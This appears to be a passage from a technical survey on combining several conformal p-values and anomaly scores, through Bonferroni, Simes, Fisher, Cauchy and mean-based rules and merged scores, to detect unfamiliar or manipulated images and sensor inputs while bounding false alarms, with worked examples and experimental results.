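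Simes conjectured that the bound also holds under positive dependence. Later authors proved this under a condition that *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) describes and relates to PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH controls the FDR. Roughly, PRDS means that if one benign p-value is larger, the others do not tend to be smaller. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives independence or PRDS as sufficient for the Simes rule. Both conditions are hard to verify for real scores because they concern the whole joint distribution, not just correlations.

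### How badly Simes can fail

With two scores, the Simes test raises an alarm in three cases: the first p-value is at most α/2, the second is at most α/2, or both lie between α/2 and α. For a benign input, each case has probability at most α/2, so the false alarm probability is at most 1.5α.

It can reach that bound. Suppose clean scans come in four kinds:

- With probability α/2, the first p-value is below α/2 and the second is above α.
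- With probability α/2, the second p-value is below α/2 and the first is above α.
- With probability α/2, both lie between α/2 and α.
- Otherwise, both are above α.

If the p-values spread evenly within these ranges, each is uniform between 0 and 1 on its own, as a valid p-value may be. Yet the test flags the first three kinds of scan, which make up 7.5% of clean scans at α = 0.05. The pattern is contrived, since the two scores are often moderately high together but never very high together.

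For K scores, the worst case is α times the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. To see why this is an upper limit, we can divide the interval from 0 to α into K equal bins and give each p-value in the j-th bin a weight of 1/j, and each p-value above α a weight of 0. If the Simes test raises the alarm, then for some k, at least k p-values lie in the first k bins. Each of them has a weight of at least 1/k, so the total weight is at least 1. The probability of an alarm therefore cannot exceed the expected total weight. A uniform p-value lands in any given bin with probability α/K, so the expected total weight of K of them is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

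Multiplying the Simes p-value by the harmonic sum therefore makes it universally valid. The factor is 1.83 for three scores, 3.02 for eleven and 5.19 for a hundred. In the example, the factor raises the p-value from 0.036 to 0.066, so the alarm does not go off. Magesh and colleagues use this factor in their image detector, together with a further allowance for the particular calibration set.

Vovk and colleagues report that the factor cannot be smaller in general. With three scores, the corrected rule beats Bonferroni only if the second-smallest p-value is less than 1.09 times the smallest or the largest is less than 1.64 times the smallest. In the example, Bonferroni gives 0.060, slightly better than the corrected rule's 0.066.

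With two scores, as in some detectors for messages between vehicles, there is no reason to use the harmonic factor. The corrected test flags a scan if either p-value is at most α/3 or if both are at most 2α/3. A Bonferroni rule with unequal shares, which flags a scan if the first p-value is at most 2α/3 or the second is at most α/3, flags all of those scans and more, with the same limit on false alarms. Vovk and colleagues prove that ordinary Bonferroni is the only universally valid rule for two p-values that treats both alike and cannot be improved on by another universally valid rule. For larger K, they construct a "grid harmonic" rule that improves on the harmonic-factor version of Simes.

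An engineer might still prefer plain Simes and accept some risk. *Multiple testing* (2026) reports that it is quite hard to find a form of dependence that breaks the Simes test. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) shows that the error is at most 1.26α, for α up to 0.1, when p-values are less likely to be small together than independent ones. An alarm set at the 5% level would then have a false alarm probability of at most 6.3%. However, real scores may be positively related in some conditions and negatively related in others, and neither result covers every such mixture.

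### Fisher's rule

Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values together, so it can accumulate moderate evidence from many scores. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the statistic

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability of a value at least as large. For three scores this reduces to q(1 + L + L²/2), where q is the product of the p-values and L is −ln q.

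In the example, q is 0.000096 and L is 9.25, so the combined p-value is 0.0051. This is far below the result of any other rule in this section, because Fisher's rule treats 0.020 and 0.024 as separate evidence. If both scores reacted to the same harmless puddle, Fisher's rule counts the same evidence twice.

The error is easy to see when three p-values are identical. If each is 0.08, the second and third scores add no information, so the combined p-value should be 0.08, but Fisher's rule gives 0.019. A 5% alarm would go off whenever the common p-value was 0.123 or less, so it would flag 12.3% of clean scans. The relative error is larger for stricter alarms. An alarm set at 1% would flag 6.1% of clean scans. The rule has a related problem with p-values from different inputs that share a calibration set.

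### The Cauchy combination

In *Cauchy combination test*, Liu and Xie (2018) proposed a rule that is less sensitive to dependence. With equal weights, it first computes

T = the average of tan((0.5 − p)π) over the K p-values,

and the combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. The first formula turns a uniform p-value into a draw from the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of independent standard Cauchy draws again has the standard Cauchy distribution, and so does the average of identical ones. The rule is therefore exact in both extreme cases, like Simes. In the example, T is 10.17 and the combined p-value is 0.031.

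Between those extremes, the usual guarantee is only asymptotic. Liu and Xie showed that a Cauchy distribution approximates the upper tail of T well under a wide range of correlations. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) extended such results to more kinds of dependence for related rules. In these results, the ratio of the false alarm probability to α has a limit of at most 1 as α goes to zero. This does not guarantee anything at 5% or 1%, and conformal p-values cannot become arbitrarily small.

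Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, ran simulations with 20,000 and 80,000 p-values. A nominal 5% Cauchy test had a false alarm probability above 15%, although the correlation between the underlying statistics was only about 0.1 or less. An adjusted cutoff kept the probability below about 7.5%. These figures probably overstate the error for a detector with only a dozen scores. But *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) constructs a case in which the plain Cauchy rule exceeds its false alarm limit, so the rule is not universally valid.

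Large p-values cause a separate problem, because a p-value of 1 turns into minus infinity and cancels any evidence from the other scores. Conformal p-values equal 1 whenever the new score is lower than every calibration score, and values just below 1 are almost as harmful. With two scores and 999 calibration scans, p-values of 0.001 and 0.999 cancel exactly and give a combined p-value of 0.5, whereas Bonferroni would give 0.002. Gui and colleagues explain that truncated versions of the rule avoid this by limiting how negative a single term can be.

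They also find that, for very small α, the truncated rule has an advantage over Bonferroni only if p-values tend to become extremely small together and the signal is not confined to very few scores. Correlated normal statistics meet the first condition only if the correlation is perfect, so the rule may add less power than its popularity suggests.

### Averages

Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, set out universally valid rules based on three familiar averages. The combined p-value is one of the following:

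- 2 × the arithmetic mean
- e × the geometric mean, where e is about 2.718
- e ln K × the harmonic mean, for K greater than 2

The multipliers are needed because a plain average of p-values is not a valid p-value. Suppose that whenever one of two p-values is below α, the other is too, and the two then sum to α. This happens with probability α, and their mean is then α/2. A benign input therefore gets a mean of α/2 or less twice as often as it should.

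Doubling the arithmetic mean of the p-values always gives a valid p-value. Let the score of a p-value p be 2 − 2p/α if p is below α, and 0 otherwise. If the mean of the p-values is at most α/2, their average score is at least 1. A uniform p-value has an expected score of α, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the mean is at most α/2 is at most α.

In the example, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 0.081, 0.046 and 0.031, which give combined p-values of 0.163, 0.124 and 0.093. None is low enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Vovk and Wang also calculate exact multipliers for small K. For three scores, the exact multiplier reduces the geometric result to 0.116. The harmonic result also falls but stays above 0.05, so the decision doesn't change.

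The geometric mean contains the same information as Fisher's statistic, so the difference between 0.005 and 0.124 comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Chen, Liu and colleagues measure the effect of this assumption as the factor by which a threshold that is valid for independent p-values must shrink to be valid under any dependence. With 50 p-values at the 1% level, the factor is about 70 for the geometric mean, 6.6 for the Cauchy rule and 4.5 for Simes. It is only 1.005 for Bonferroni, so assuming independence barely changes that rule's threshold.

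Some users apply the harmonic mean without a multiplier because it often gives nearly the same result as the Cauchy rule. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is invalid at every alarm level, even for independent, uniform p-values. In that case the Simes p-value is exactly uniform, and the harmonic mean is never larger than it and usually smaller. The multiplier needed at a fixed level grows without limit as K increases.

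### One example through every rule

The table gives the combined p-values for the example and two other patterns, one where a single score reacts and another where all three agree.

| Rule | Dependence it tolerates | 0.020, 0.024, 0.20 | 0.010, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.020, 0.020, 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Simes | Independence, PRDS | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
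| Simes with harmonic factor | Any | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Fisher | Independence | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.0007 |
| Cauchy | Independence, identical p-values; otherwise approximate for small α | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | Any | 0.163 | 0.673 | 0.040 |
| e × geometric mean | Any | 0.124 | 0.369 | 0.054 |
| e ln K × harmonic mean | Any | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.060 |

At α = 0.05, only Simes, Fisher and Cauchy flag the original example, and all three rely on assumptions about dependence. Among the rules that are valid under any dependence, only Bonferroni flags the scan with a single small p-value. If all three p-values are 0.020, the harmonic-factor Simes rule and the arithmetic mean raise an alarm, but Bonferroni does not.

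The best rule therefore depends on whether an attack is likely to disturb one score or all of them. The engineer has to choose the rule in advance, because running every rule and keeping the smallest p-value would again give a clean scan several chances to be wrongly flagged.

### Merging the scores before calibration

All these rules are designed to allow for dependence that the engineer cannot describe. But if the engineer has all K scores for every calibration scan, they can use those scans to estimate how often two scores are high together on clean data.

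The engineer first fixes a function that merges the K scores into one number, such as their sum or maximum. The detector applies this function to every calibration scan and to the new scan, then ranks the new scan's merged score among the others. This rank gives an ordinary conformal p-value for a single score. The p-value is valid however the K scores depend on one another, because the proof for a single score allows any function fixed beforehand.

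The detector can also correct Fisher's rule by treating Fisher's statistic as a merged score and ranking it against its values on clean scans, instead of using the chi-square distribution. If three scores are copies of one another, the statistic puts scans in the same order as any one of the scores. A scan with three p-values of 0.08 then gets a combined p-value of 0.08 instead of the 0.019 given by the chi-square distribution.

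Scores on different scales need to be made comparable before they are combined. If one score counts disagreements between 0 and 10 and another measures a distance in the thousands, the distance will dominate their sum even if it is less informative. Reehorst and Schniter convert each score to a standard normal scale using its rank among the training images. They then merge the scores and calibrate the result on separate images.

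They derive their own merging formula, a generalized likelihood ratio test, by modelling the converted scores as independent. They do not expect independence to hold in practice, but a wrong model can only reduce detection power. The formula gives odd-looking scores a weight that grows with the square of their oddness, and ordinary-looking scores can offset them only slightly.

In image tests that combined 24 scores, this formula had an average AUROC of 0.968 with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the benign data. Fisher's statistic and Stouffer's, which is a scaled sum of the converted scores, both reached 0.967, compared with 0.956 for Simes and 0.955 for Bonferroni. This formula, Fisher and Stouffer also had the highest detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. Bonferroni ranked the images less accurately, presumably because the unfamiliar images produced unusual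 values on many scores at once and Bonferroni uses only the most extreme. Its cautious threshold was not the cause, since the comparison set every rule's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on the test images.

### When a merged score hides an attack

Merging scores can also discard the evidence of an anomaly. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with two scores that are independent and standard normal for benign inputs. Suppose an anomaly raises the first score by 1 on average and lowers the second by 1. The sum has the same distribution as for benign inputs, so an alarm based on it with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of these anomalies. The Simes test catches about 17%. If the shifts are 3 and −3, the sum still catches 5%, while the Simes test catches about 85%.

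Summing the scores works better than Simes when both scores rise. When each score shifts up by 1, the sum catches about 41% of anomalies and Simes about 32%. Summing averages out the noise in the scores, which helps if they carry the same signal but hurts if their signals cancel.

The cancellation comes from summing the scores, not from merging them as such. A detector could instead calibrate the larger of the two scores. At the same 5% level, it would catch about 17% of anomalies shifted by (1, −1) and 31% of those shifted by (1, 1), practically the same as Simes. Unlike Simes, it would keep its false alarm guarantee under any dependence.

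### Choosing a route

Merging the scores before computing a p-value is usually better if every calibration scan has all the scores and the set of scores stays fixed. It avoids correcting for forms of dependence that never occur, and it needs less calibration data for strict alarms. With eleven scores and an alarm level of 0.1%, a merged score can trigger an alarm with as few as 999 calibration scans. Bonferroni needs 10,999 scans before one extreme score can trigger the alarm alone, and the harmonic-factor Simes rule needs about 33,200. A merged score also works directly with the search for a stricter threshold, which protects against an unlucky calibration set.

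Combining p-values makes more sense than merging the scores when the scores have separate calibration sets. For example, a camera supplier and a lidar supplier may each deliver a detector that outputs only a p-value, and nobody may have recorded both scores on the same clean drives. Combining p-values is also more practical when the available scores vary from scan to scan, for instance because a camera is sometimes off. A merged score would need a separate calibration for every combination of sensors, whereas Bonferroni needs only the current number of p-values. This requires that the reason a score is missing does not make the remaining p-values invalid.

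For this second route, Bonferroni is a sensible default with a few scores, especially if an attack may disturb only one of them. The harmonic-factor Simes rule is worth considering when there are many scores and several are likely to react with similar strength. Plain Simes and the Cauchy rule will often detect more, but an engineer who uses them should measure their false alarm rate on separate clean scans. If those scans have all the scores, the engineer could also use them to calibrate a merged score, which would replace the unproven assumption with a guarantee.

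## Combining network statistics to flag unfamiliar images

Magesh and colleagues built a detector that combines several p-values from one image to flag inputs unlike a network's training data, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The detector computes up to eleven scores inside an image classifier, converts each to a conformal p-value, and flags the image if a corrected BH rule rejects at least one hypothesis. The experiments didn't include tampered images, but a detector could apply the same steps to a camera image of a stickered traffic sign.

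The detector uses values from inside the network because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, adds a more theoretical reason. A well-trained network labels nearly all its training images correctly, so pairs of image and predicted label are almost the same as pairs of image and true label. Comparing a new pair with them tests whether the image is unusual, but not whether this particular network handles it well. Testing the network therefore requires other, intermediate quantities that it computes.

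Magesh and colleagues want to catch any untrustworthy output, including mistakes on familiar images. But under the false alarm guarantee, flagging a familiar image counts as a false alarm even when the network gets it wrong, because the image comes from the same source as the calibration set.

### Three kinds of score

A classifier processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features, and the last layer gives one number for each class, such as cat or truck.

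The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. For each class c, the engineer computes the average feature vector μ_c over the training images, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary and correlate within classes. The score for an image with features g is the smallest value, over all classes, of

(g − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ_c).

Dividing by the usual variation keeps naturally noisy features from dominating the score. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, and 100 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1.

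The Gram-matrix deviation uses each layer's Gram matrix, which contains the products of pairs of features and so records which features are active together. For each class, the engineer stores the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images. The detector then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, as a fraction of the nearest limit. If an entry ranged from 2 to 10 for training images of cats, and a new image classified as a cat gives 15, that entry contributes 0.5. The detector repeats this with the features raised to each power from 1 to 10, where higher powers give more weight to the strongest features.

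The energy score uses only the outputs f₁, …, f_C for the C classes:

−T × ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_C/T)).

The constant T controls how much the largest output dominates. With T = 1 and three classes, an image with outputs of 10, 0 and 0 has an energy of −10.0, while one with outputs of 1, 1 and 1 has an energy of −2.1. The second image gets the higher, more suspicious score because none of its outputs is large. Magesh and colleagues set T to 100.

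They tested two networks, ResNet34 and DenseNet. For ResNet34, they used the energy score plus Mahalanobis and Gram scores from each of five layers, eleven scores in total. For DenseNet, they used four layers, which gave nine scores.

### The corrected BH rule

The detector ranks each score against the same score on the calibration images, which gives K conformal p-values. It sorts them and flags the image if, for at least one k, the k-th smallest p-value is at most

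αk / (C(K) × K), where C(K) = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

This is the Simes test with its thresholds divided by C(K). The harmonic sum allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. The engineer chooses ε. A small value keeps the thresholds high, which helps detection, but it requires more calibration images.

With eleven scores, an α of 0.1 and an ε of 1, splitting α equally among the scores gives a first threshold of 0.0091. Dividing by the harmonic sum, 3.02, lowers it to 0.0030, and dividing by 1 + ε lowers it to 0.0015. The thresholds then rise in equal steps, to 0.0030 for the second-smallest p-value and 0.0166 for the eleventh. An image whose two smallest p-values are 0.0020 and 0.0028 would set off the alarm, because the second is below its threshold of 0.0030.

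### What the theorem promises

The guarantee is calibration-conditional. If the calibration set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, the detector flags a new clean image with probability at most α. This is Theorem 1 in the preprint and Theorem 2 in the journal version. Lemma 1 defines "large enough".

The lemma concerns the probability, for the calibration set in use, that a clean image gets a p-value below a given threshold. With K scores and K thresholds, there are K² such probabilities. Each follows a Beta distribution over calibration sets, as the false alarm probability of a single score does. For the k-th threshold and n calibration images, let a_k be the integer part of (n + 1)αk / (C(K)K). The distribution is Beta(a_k, n + 1 − a_k), with mean a_k/(n + 1). The lemma requires that, for every k, a draw from this distribution is at most (1 +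 ε) times the mean with probability at least 1 − δ/K².

If the condition holds, each of the K² chances exceeds its limit with probability at most δ/K². By the union bound, the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of these K² bounds, which is δ, however the scores depend on each other.

Outside those unlucky cases, the chance that a clean p-value falls below the k-th threshold is at most (1 + ε) times that threshold, which equals αk divided by the product of K and the harmonic sum. A harmonic-corrected Simes test would have the same limits if the engineer knew the distribution of clean scores exactly. The proof of the harmonic correction then shows that the false alarm probability is at most α.

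### The theorem at the experiments' own settings

Magesh and colleagues plot the calibration sizes that the lemma requires for five scores and an ε of 1, a value they call conservative. Their experiments use nine or eleven scores and 5,000 calibration images. The figures below are new calculations for eleven scores and an α of 0.1.

With ε = 1, an image can trigger the first threshold only if its score exceeds the seventh-largest calibration score. The relevant distribution is Beta(7, 4994), and a draw from it has about a 1.4% chance of exceeding twice the distribution's mean. The lemma requires this chance to be at most δ/121, so δ would have to be at least 1.7. Since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the theorem as stated gives no guarantee here.

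Raising ε to 2 lowers the first threshold to 0.0010. To meet it, an image must now score above the fifth-largest calibration score. But the limit is now three times the mean, and a draw from the Beta distribution exceeds that limit only about 0.085% of the time. Multiplying this probability by 121 gives a δ of about 0.10, so the theorem guarantees, with 90% confidence, a false alarm probability of at most 10%.

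The failure at ε = 1 comes mostly from a loose bound in the lemma, which treats all 121 chances as if they were as likely to break their limits as those for the strictest threshold. The risk is far smaller for the other thresholds, which depend on more calibration scores. The lemma also rounds the limits down slightly. The actual risks add up to about 0.09, so the theorem's conclusion does hold at ε = 1 with about 91% confidence.

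The journal version also includes a Bonferroni rule, which flags an image if any p-value is at most α/((1 + ε)K). It has the same kind of guarantee but doesn't need the harmonic sum, and its condition involves only K chances instead of K². The table compares the three options.

| Rule | Strictest threshold | Calibration score to beat | δ from the published condition | δ from adding the actual risks |
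|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected BH, ε = 1 | 0.0015 | 7th largest | 1.7 (no guarantee) | 0.09 |
| Corrected BH, ε = 2 | 0.0010 | 5th largest | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Bonferroni, ε = 1 | 0.0045 | 22nd largest | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

With ε = 1, Bonferroni has both the stronger guarantee and the higher first threshold. The corrected BH rule flags an image that Bonferroni misses only if at least four of the eleven p-values are small, for example four at or below 0.0060, or five at or below 0.0075. This could still happen often, because neighbouring layers of a network tend to react to the same things.

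Meeting the published condition for the corrected BH rule with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 would take about 10,600 calibration images. For a false alarm probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, it would take just over a million. Merging the eleven scores into one before calibration requires much less calibration data. With 5,000 calibration images, searching for a stricter threshold would give an alarm threshold of about 9.5% for a merged score, and the engineer would have 90% confidence that the false alarm probability stays below 10%.

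Haroush and colleagues had already combined statistics from a network's layers, using rules based on Simes and Fisher, and then calibrated the result. Magesh and colleagues object that this method gives only a marginal guarantee and applies only to convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Neither limit applies to merging in general, because the threshold search works with a merged score from any model.

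### Detection rates on small photographs

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the familiar data. The foreign images come from SVHN, which shows house numbers; ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object; and LSUN and iSUN, which show scenes. A second round uses SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as one of the foreign sets. The engineers build the detectors without using any foreign images.

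The next table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four foreign collections, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Detector | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram deviation, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Vote: at least half of all scores high | 81.1–91.3% | 81.0–83.8% |
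| Bonferroni, all scores | 95.9–97.0% | 91.1–96.5% |
| Corrected BH, all scores | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

The combination is more accurate than the single-score detectors, and its accuracy varies much less across datasets. With DenseNet, the energy score alone flags 96.9% of LSUN images but only 42.4% of SVHN images, so testing it only on LSUN would be badly misleading.

The individual rejections help explain this. With ResNet34, the Mahalanobis scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 often reject for LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN, but not for SVHN, where the layer 4 scores are more useful. A vote that requires half of the scores to be high can therefore miss an image with high scores from only a few layers, whereas the corrected BH rule can flag it.

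With SVHN as the familiar data, the full combination detected between 95.2% and 100% of unfamiliar images. Detection was harder with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Magesh and colleagues left out the energy score in this case because they expected it to work poorly with CIFAR-100's hundred classes, and the remaining scores together detected only 72.8% of SVHN images with ResNet34 and 70.8% with DenseNet. With DenseNet, the summed Gram deviation alone detected 77.9%, so adding the other scores made detection worse.

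Some of the gain also comes from using more layers, since the Mahalanobis baseline uses only one. When Magesh and colleagues applied the corrected BH rule to Mahalanobis scores from all five ResNet34 layers, it caught 98.1% of LSUN images, slightly more than with all eleven scores. Their claim to the best result in every case holds only if the best subset of scores is chosen for each foreign collection after seeing the results. The rates for the full combination are a fairer measure of how a detector would perform on unknown images.

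These rates are also weak evidence of power at the guaranteed thresholds. If each rule's threshold is set to produce 10% false alarms, as is usual in such comparisons, C(K) has no effect, because dividing every threshold by a constant is the same as choosing a smaller α. The comparison then measures how well the Simes ordering separates familiar from foreign images. A detector that divided its thresholds by C(K) would normally raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer foreign images.

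Magesh and colleagues separately measured the false alarm probability with the guaranteed thresholds. It stayed within the theoretical limit in all four combinations of network and familiar data. For ResNet34 with SVHN it came close to the limit, which is surprising because the harmonic sum alone makes the thresholds about three times stricter than those of the plain Simes test. One possible explanation is that the 5,000 calibration images came from the training data. If the pre-trained network had already learned from them, their scores would be too low for a fair comparison with new images.

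### From photographs to driving scenes

A false alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a vehicle, because at ten images a second it means one false alarm every second. The experiments do not show how the combination would perform at 0.1%, where only the most extreme clean scores matter.

The foreign images also differ from the calibration data across the whole image. A house number has almost nothing in common with a photograph of a frog, so many features can reveal the difference. A sticker on a traffic sign changes only a small part of an ordinary street scene, and the rest still matches the calibration data. Tests on driving scenes with actual manipulations would have to show whether the same scores can detect the sticker.

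Also, no one chose the foreign images to fool the detector. The 97% detection rate on LSUN applies to a fixed collection of scenes, but an attacker can look for images among the 3% that the detector misses.

### Scoring transformed copies of an image

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) obtains several scores for one image in a different way. It trains a network on familiar images to recognise how an image has been transformed, for example by rotating, scaling or shifting it. The network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar images. For each new image, the detector applies several random transformations, measures the network's error on each copy and adds up the errors.

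The detector then ranks this sum against the sums for calibration images to get a single conformal p-value, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary. The calibration images and the new image must each get their own independent random transformations from the same distribution, because otherwise their scores might not be exchangeable. The guarantee is marginal, and when Kaur and colleagues checked it with calibration sets of 1,000 images, the false alarm rate stayed below the chosen level on average.

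Adding copies reduces the noise in the score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a 10% false alarm rate, going from one copy to five raised the detection rate for SVHN from 84.1% to 93.8%, and for LSUN from 55.7% to 64.2%. Twenty copies raised the rates to 97.1% and 67.5%. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, the detection rate with twenty copies was only 51.2%, about the same as the 50.5% from a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence.

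The corrected BH rule caught 98.0% of LSUN images with ResNet34, so it appears much better on that collection. The comparison is rough, because the networks were trained on different tasks and the two groups may have prepared the foreign images differently. An engineer could combine the methods by adding the transformation error as a twelfth score.

Kaur and colleagues also tested their detector on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They used four standard attacks on two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With five copies, the AUROC was between 0.950 and 0.966 for every attack. A Mahalanobis detector trained on examples of one attack reached 0.999 on that attack but only 0.781 on another.

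This is closer to the problem of manipulated sensor data, but the AUROC does not give the detection rate at a strict alarm level. The attacks also targeted only the classifiers, not the detector, which used a separate network. An attacker who knew about that network could try to fool the detector too.

### Combined detectors since 2025

Newer image studies support using several scores, but they mostly merge them into one. Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiplies several existing scores. On ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with a thousand classes of photographs, the combined score detected about 72% of foreign images at a 5% false alarm rate with one of the two networks tested. Rakotoarivony reports this as a 6% improvement over the best earlier method. At least nine methods ranked in the top three for at least one pairing of network and foreign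 image collection, which confirms that the best single score depends heavily on the test.

Rakotoarivony also gives a proof that multiplying scores helps, but it concerns the gap between the average scores of familiar and foreign images. Doubling every score doubles that gap without changing which images the detector can tell apart, so the experiments are better evidence.

Recent work also seems to show that layers are more useful together than alone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studied scores based on the classifier's confidence and found that any single intermediate layer improved on the final layer only slightly and inconsistently. Averaging scores over several layers steadily reduced errors for versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) also combines layers, using a weighted average of their scores.

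Formal guarantees have spread more slowly than combined scores. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), the energy score remains widely used, but engineers tune its thresholds on validation data, which gives no formal guarantee for new inputs. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) gives each of three detectors its own conformal threshold at the 5% level and accepts an input only if all three do. The paper states that this provides no joint guarantee. Up to 15% of benign inputs could fail at least one check.

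*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring two parts of its detector to agree before it raises an alarm. The detector looks for adversarial images aimed at CLIP. It averages three scores from networks trained on examples of attacks. The threshold for this average is set on clean images, with a calculation equivalent to the search for a stricter threshold. A separate classifier then checks each alarm and can cancel it. Since this second step can only remove alarms, the limit on false alarms for the average also holds for the whole detector, however the two parts depend on each other. The second step may also cancel some correct alarms.

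On the same test images, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean images, while the strongest competing detector caught 95.56% and raised 89. Both false alarm rates are far below the 10% rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments. However, the detector had the advantage of learning from attacks, and the test attacks targeted only CLIP's classification. At ten images a second, it would still raise about ten false alarms an hour.

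## Testing many inputs together and limiting the share of false flags

The detectors in the previous section test one image at a time. A fleet operator with a day of recordings, or a vehicle that receives messages from several neighbours, has many inputs to test and usually only one calibration set. A fixed cutoff for each p-value limits the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, but not the share of flags that are wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them manipulated, the reviewer received about 179 images at a cutoff of 0.01, and 55% of those were benign.

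The BH rule limits the FDR by letting the m p-values in a batch determine the cutoff, which is kα/m if the rule flags k inputs. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, give an equivalent description for conformal p-values. For any score threshold s, the calibration set provides an estimate of the share of flags that would be false:

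estimated false share = [m × (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)] / (number of batch scores ≥ s).

The BH rule uses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false flags is at most α. Suppose a batch has 500 scans and the calibration set has 999. If 40 batch scores but only 3 calibration scores reach a threshold s, the estimated number of false flags is 500 × (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 2, which is 5% of the 40.

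In the example with 10,000 images, suppose the detector still catches 60 of the manipulated images at a much stricter cutoff. With a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff is about 0.00067, and the reviewer receives about 67 images, of which about 7 are benign. P-values that small require a calibration set of at least 1,500 images.

### How a shared calibration set links the p-values

Suppose the calibration set contains a single scan, and two clean scans arrive, all three drawn independently. A new scan gets a p-value of 1/2 if it scores above the calibration scan and 1 otherwise, with equal probability. Both p-values are 1/2 exactly when the calibration scan has the lowest of the three scores, which happens with probability 1/3. If the p-values were independent, that probability would be 1/4. They are dependent because a low calibration score lowers both, even though the scans themselves are independent.

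For n calibration inputs and continuous scores, Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two benign inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). Applying the same function to both p-values, such as a logarithm, does not change the correlation. Compared with independent p-values, sharing the calibration set multiplies the variance of a sum over m benign inputs by 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2). With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correlation is only about 0.001, which adds 0.4% to the variance for five messages from neighbouring vehicles. A batch of 3,000 scans has many more pairs, so its variance is about four times what it would be with independent p-values.

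The p-values of independent inputs are independent only once the calibration set is fixed, but the ordinary validity guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The usual proofs for multiple testing need both properties at once.

### Why the BH rule still works

Bates and colleagues resolve this by proving that the p-values are PRDS. A set of p-value lists is increasing if raising any entry of a list in the set leaves the list in the set. PRDS means that, for every benign input and every increasing set, the probability that the list of p-values lies in the set does not fall as that input's p-value rises. This fits how calibration works, since a large p-value for one benign input suggests that the calibration scores are high, which raises every other p-value too.

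An earlier theorem by Benjamini and Yekutieli then shows that BH at level α has an FDR of at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of benign inputs in the batch. If a tenth of the inputs are anomalous, a 10% target gives an FDR of at most 9%. Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the number of large p-values and raises the level to bring the FDR closer to the target. Bates and colleagues prove that this correction is valid for conformal p-values, though PRDS alone does not justify it.

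Their PRDS theorem assumes that scores are continuous and that the benign inputs in the batch are independent of one another and of the training and calibration data. Anomalous inputs may depend on one another, for example because one attacker produced them all. Marandon and colleagues weaken the independence condition, requiring only that, given the anomalous inputs, the calibration inputs and the benign inputs in the batch are exchangeable. This permits a disturbance that affects all of them alike, such as an unknown constant error in a sensor.

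A batch of consecutive scans from one drive usually fails even the weaker condition. If the operator picked the drive at random from the same mix of drives as the calibration data, each clean scan has a valid p-value on its own. But the scans in the batch resemble one another more than they resemble the calibration scans, and fog could make all of them look odd at once. BH remains valid under any dependence if the operator divides α by the harmonic sum used in the corrected Simes test (about 7.5 for a batch of 1,000). Building the batch from scans from many separate drives would often be better.

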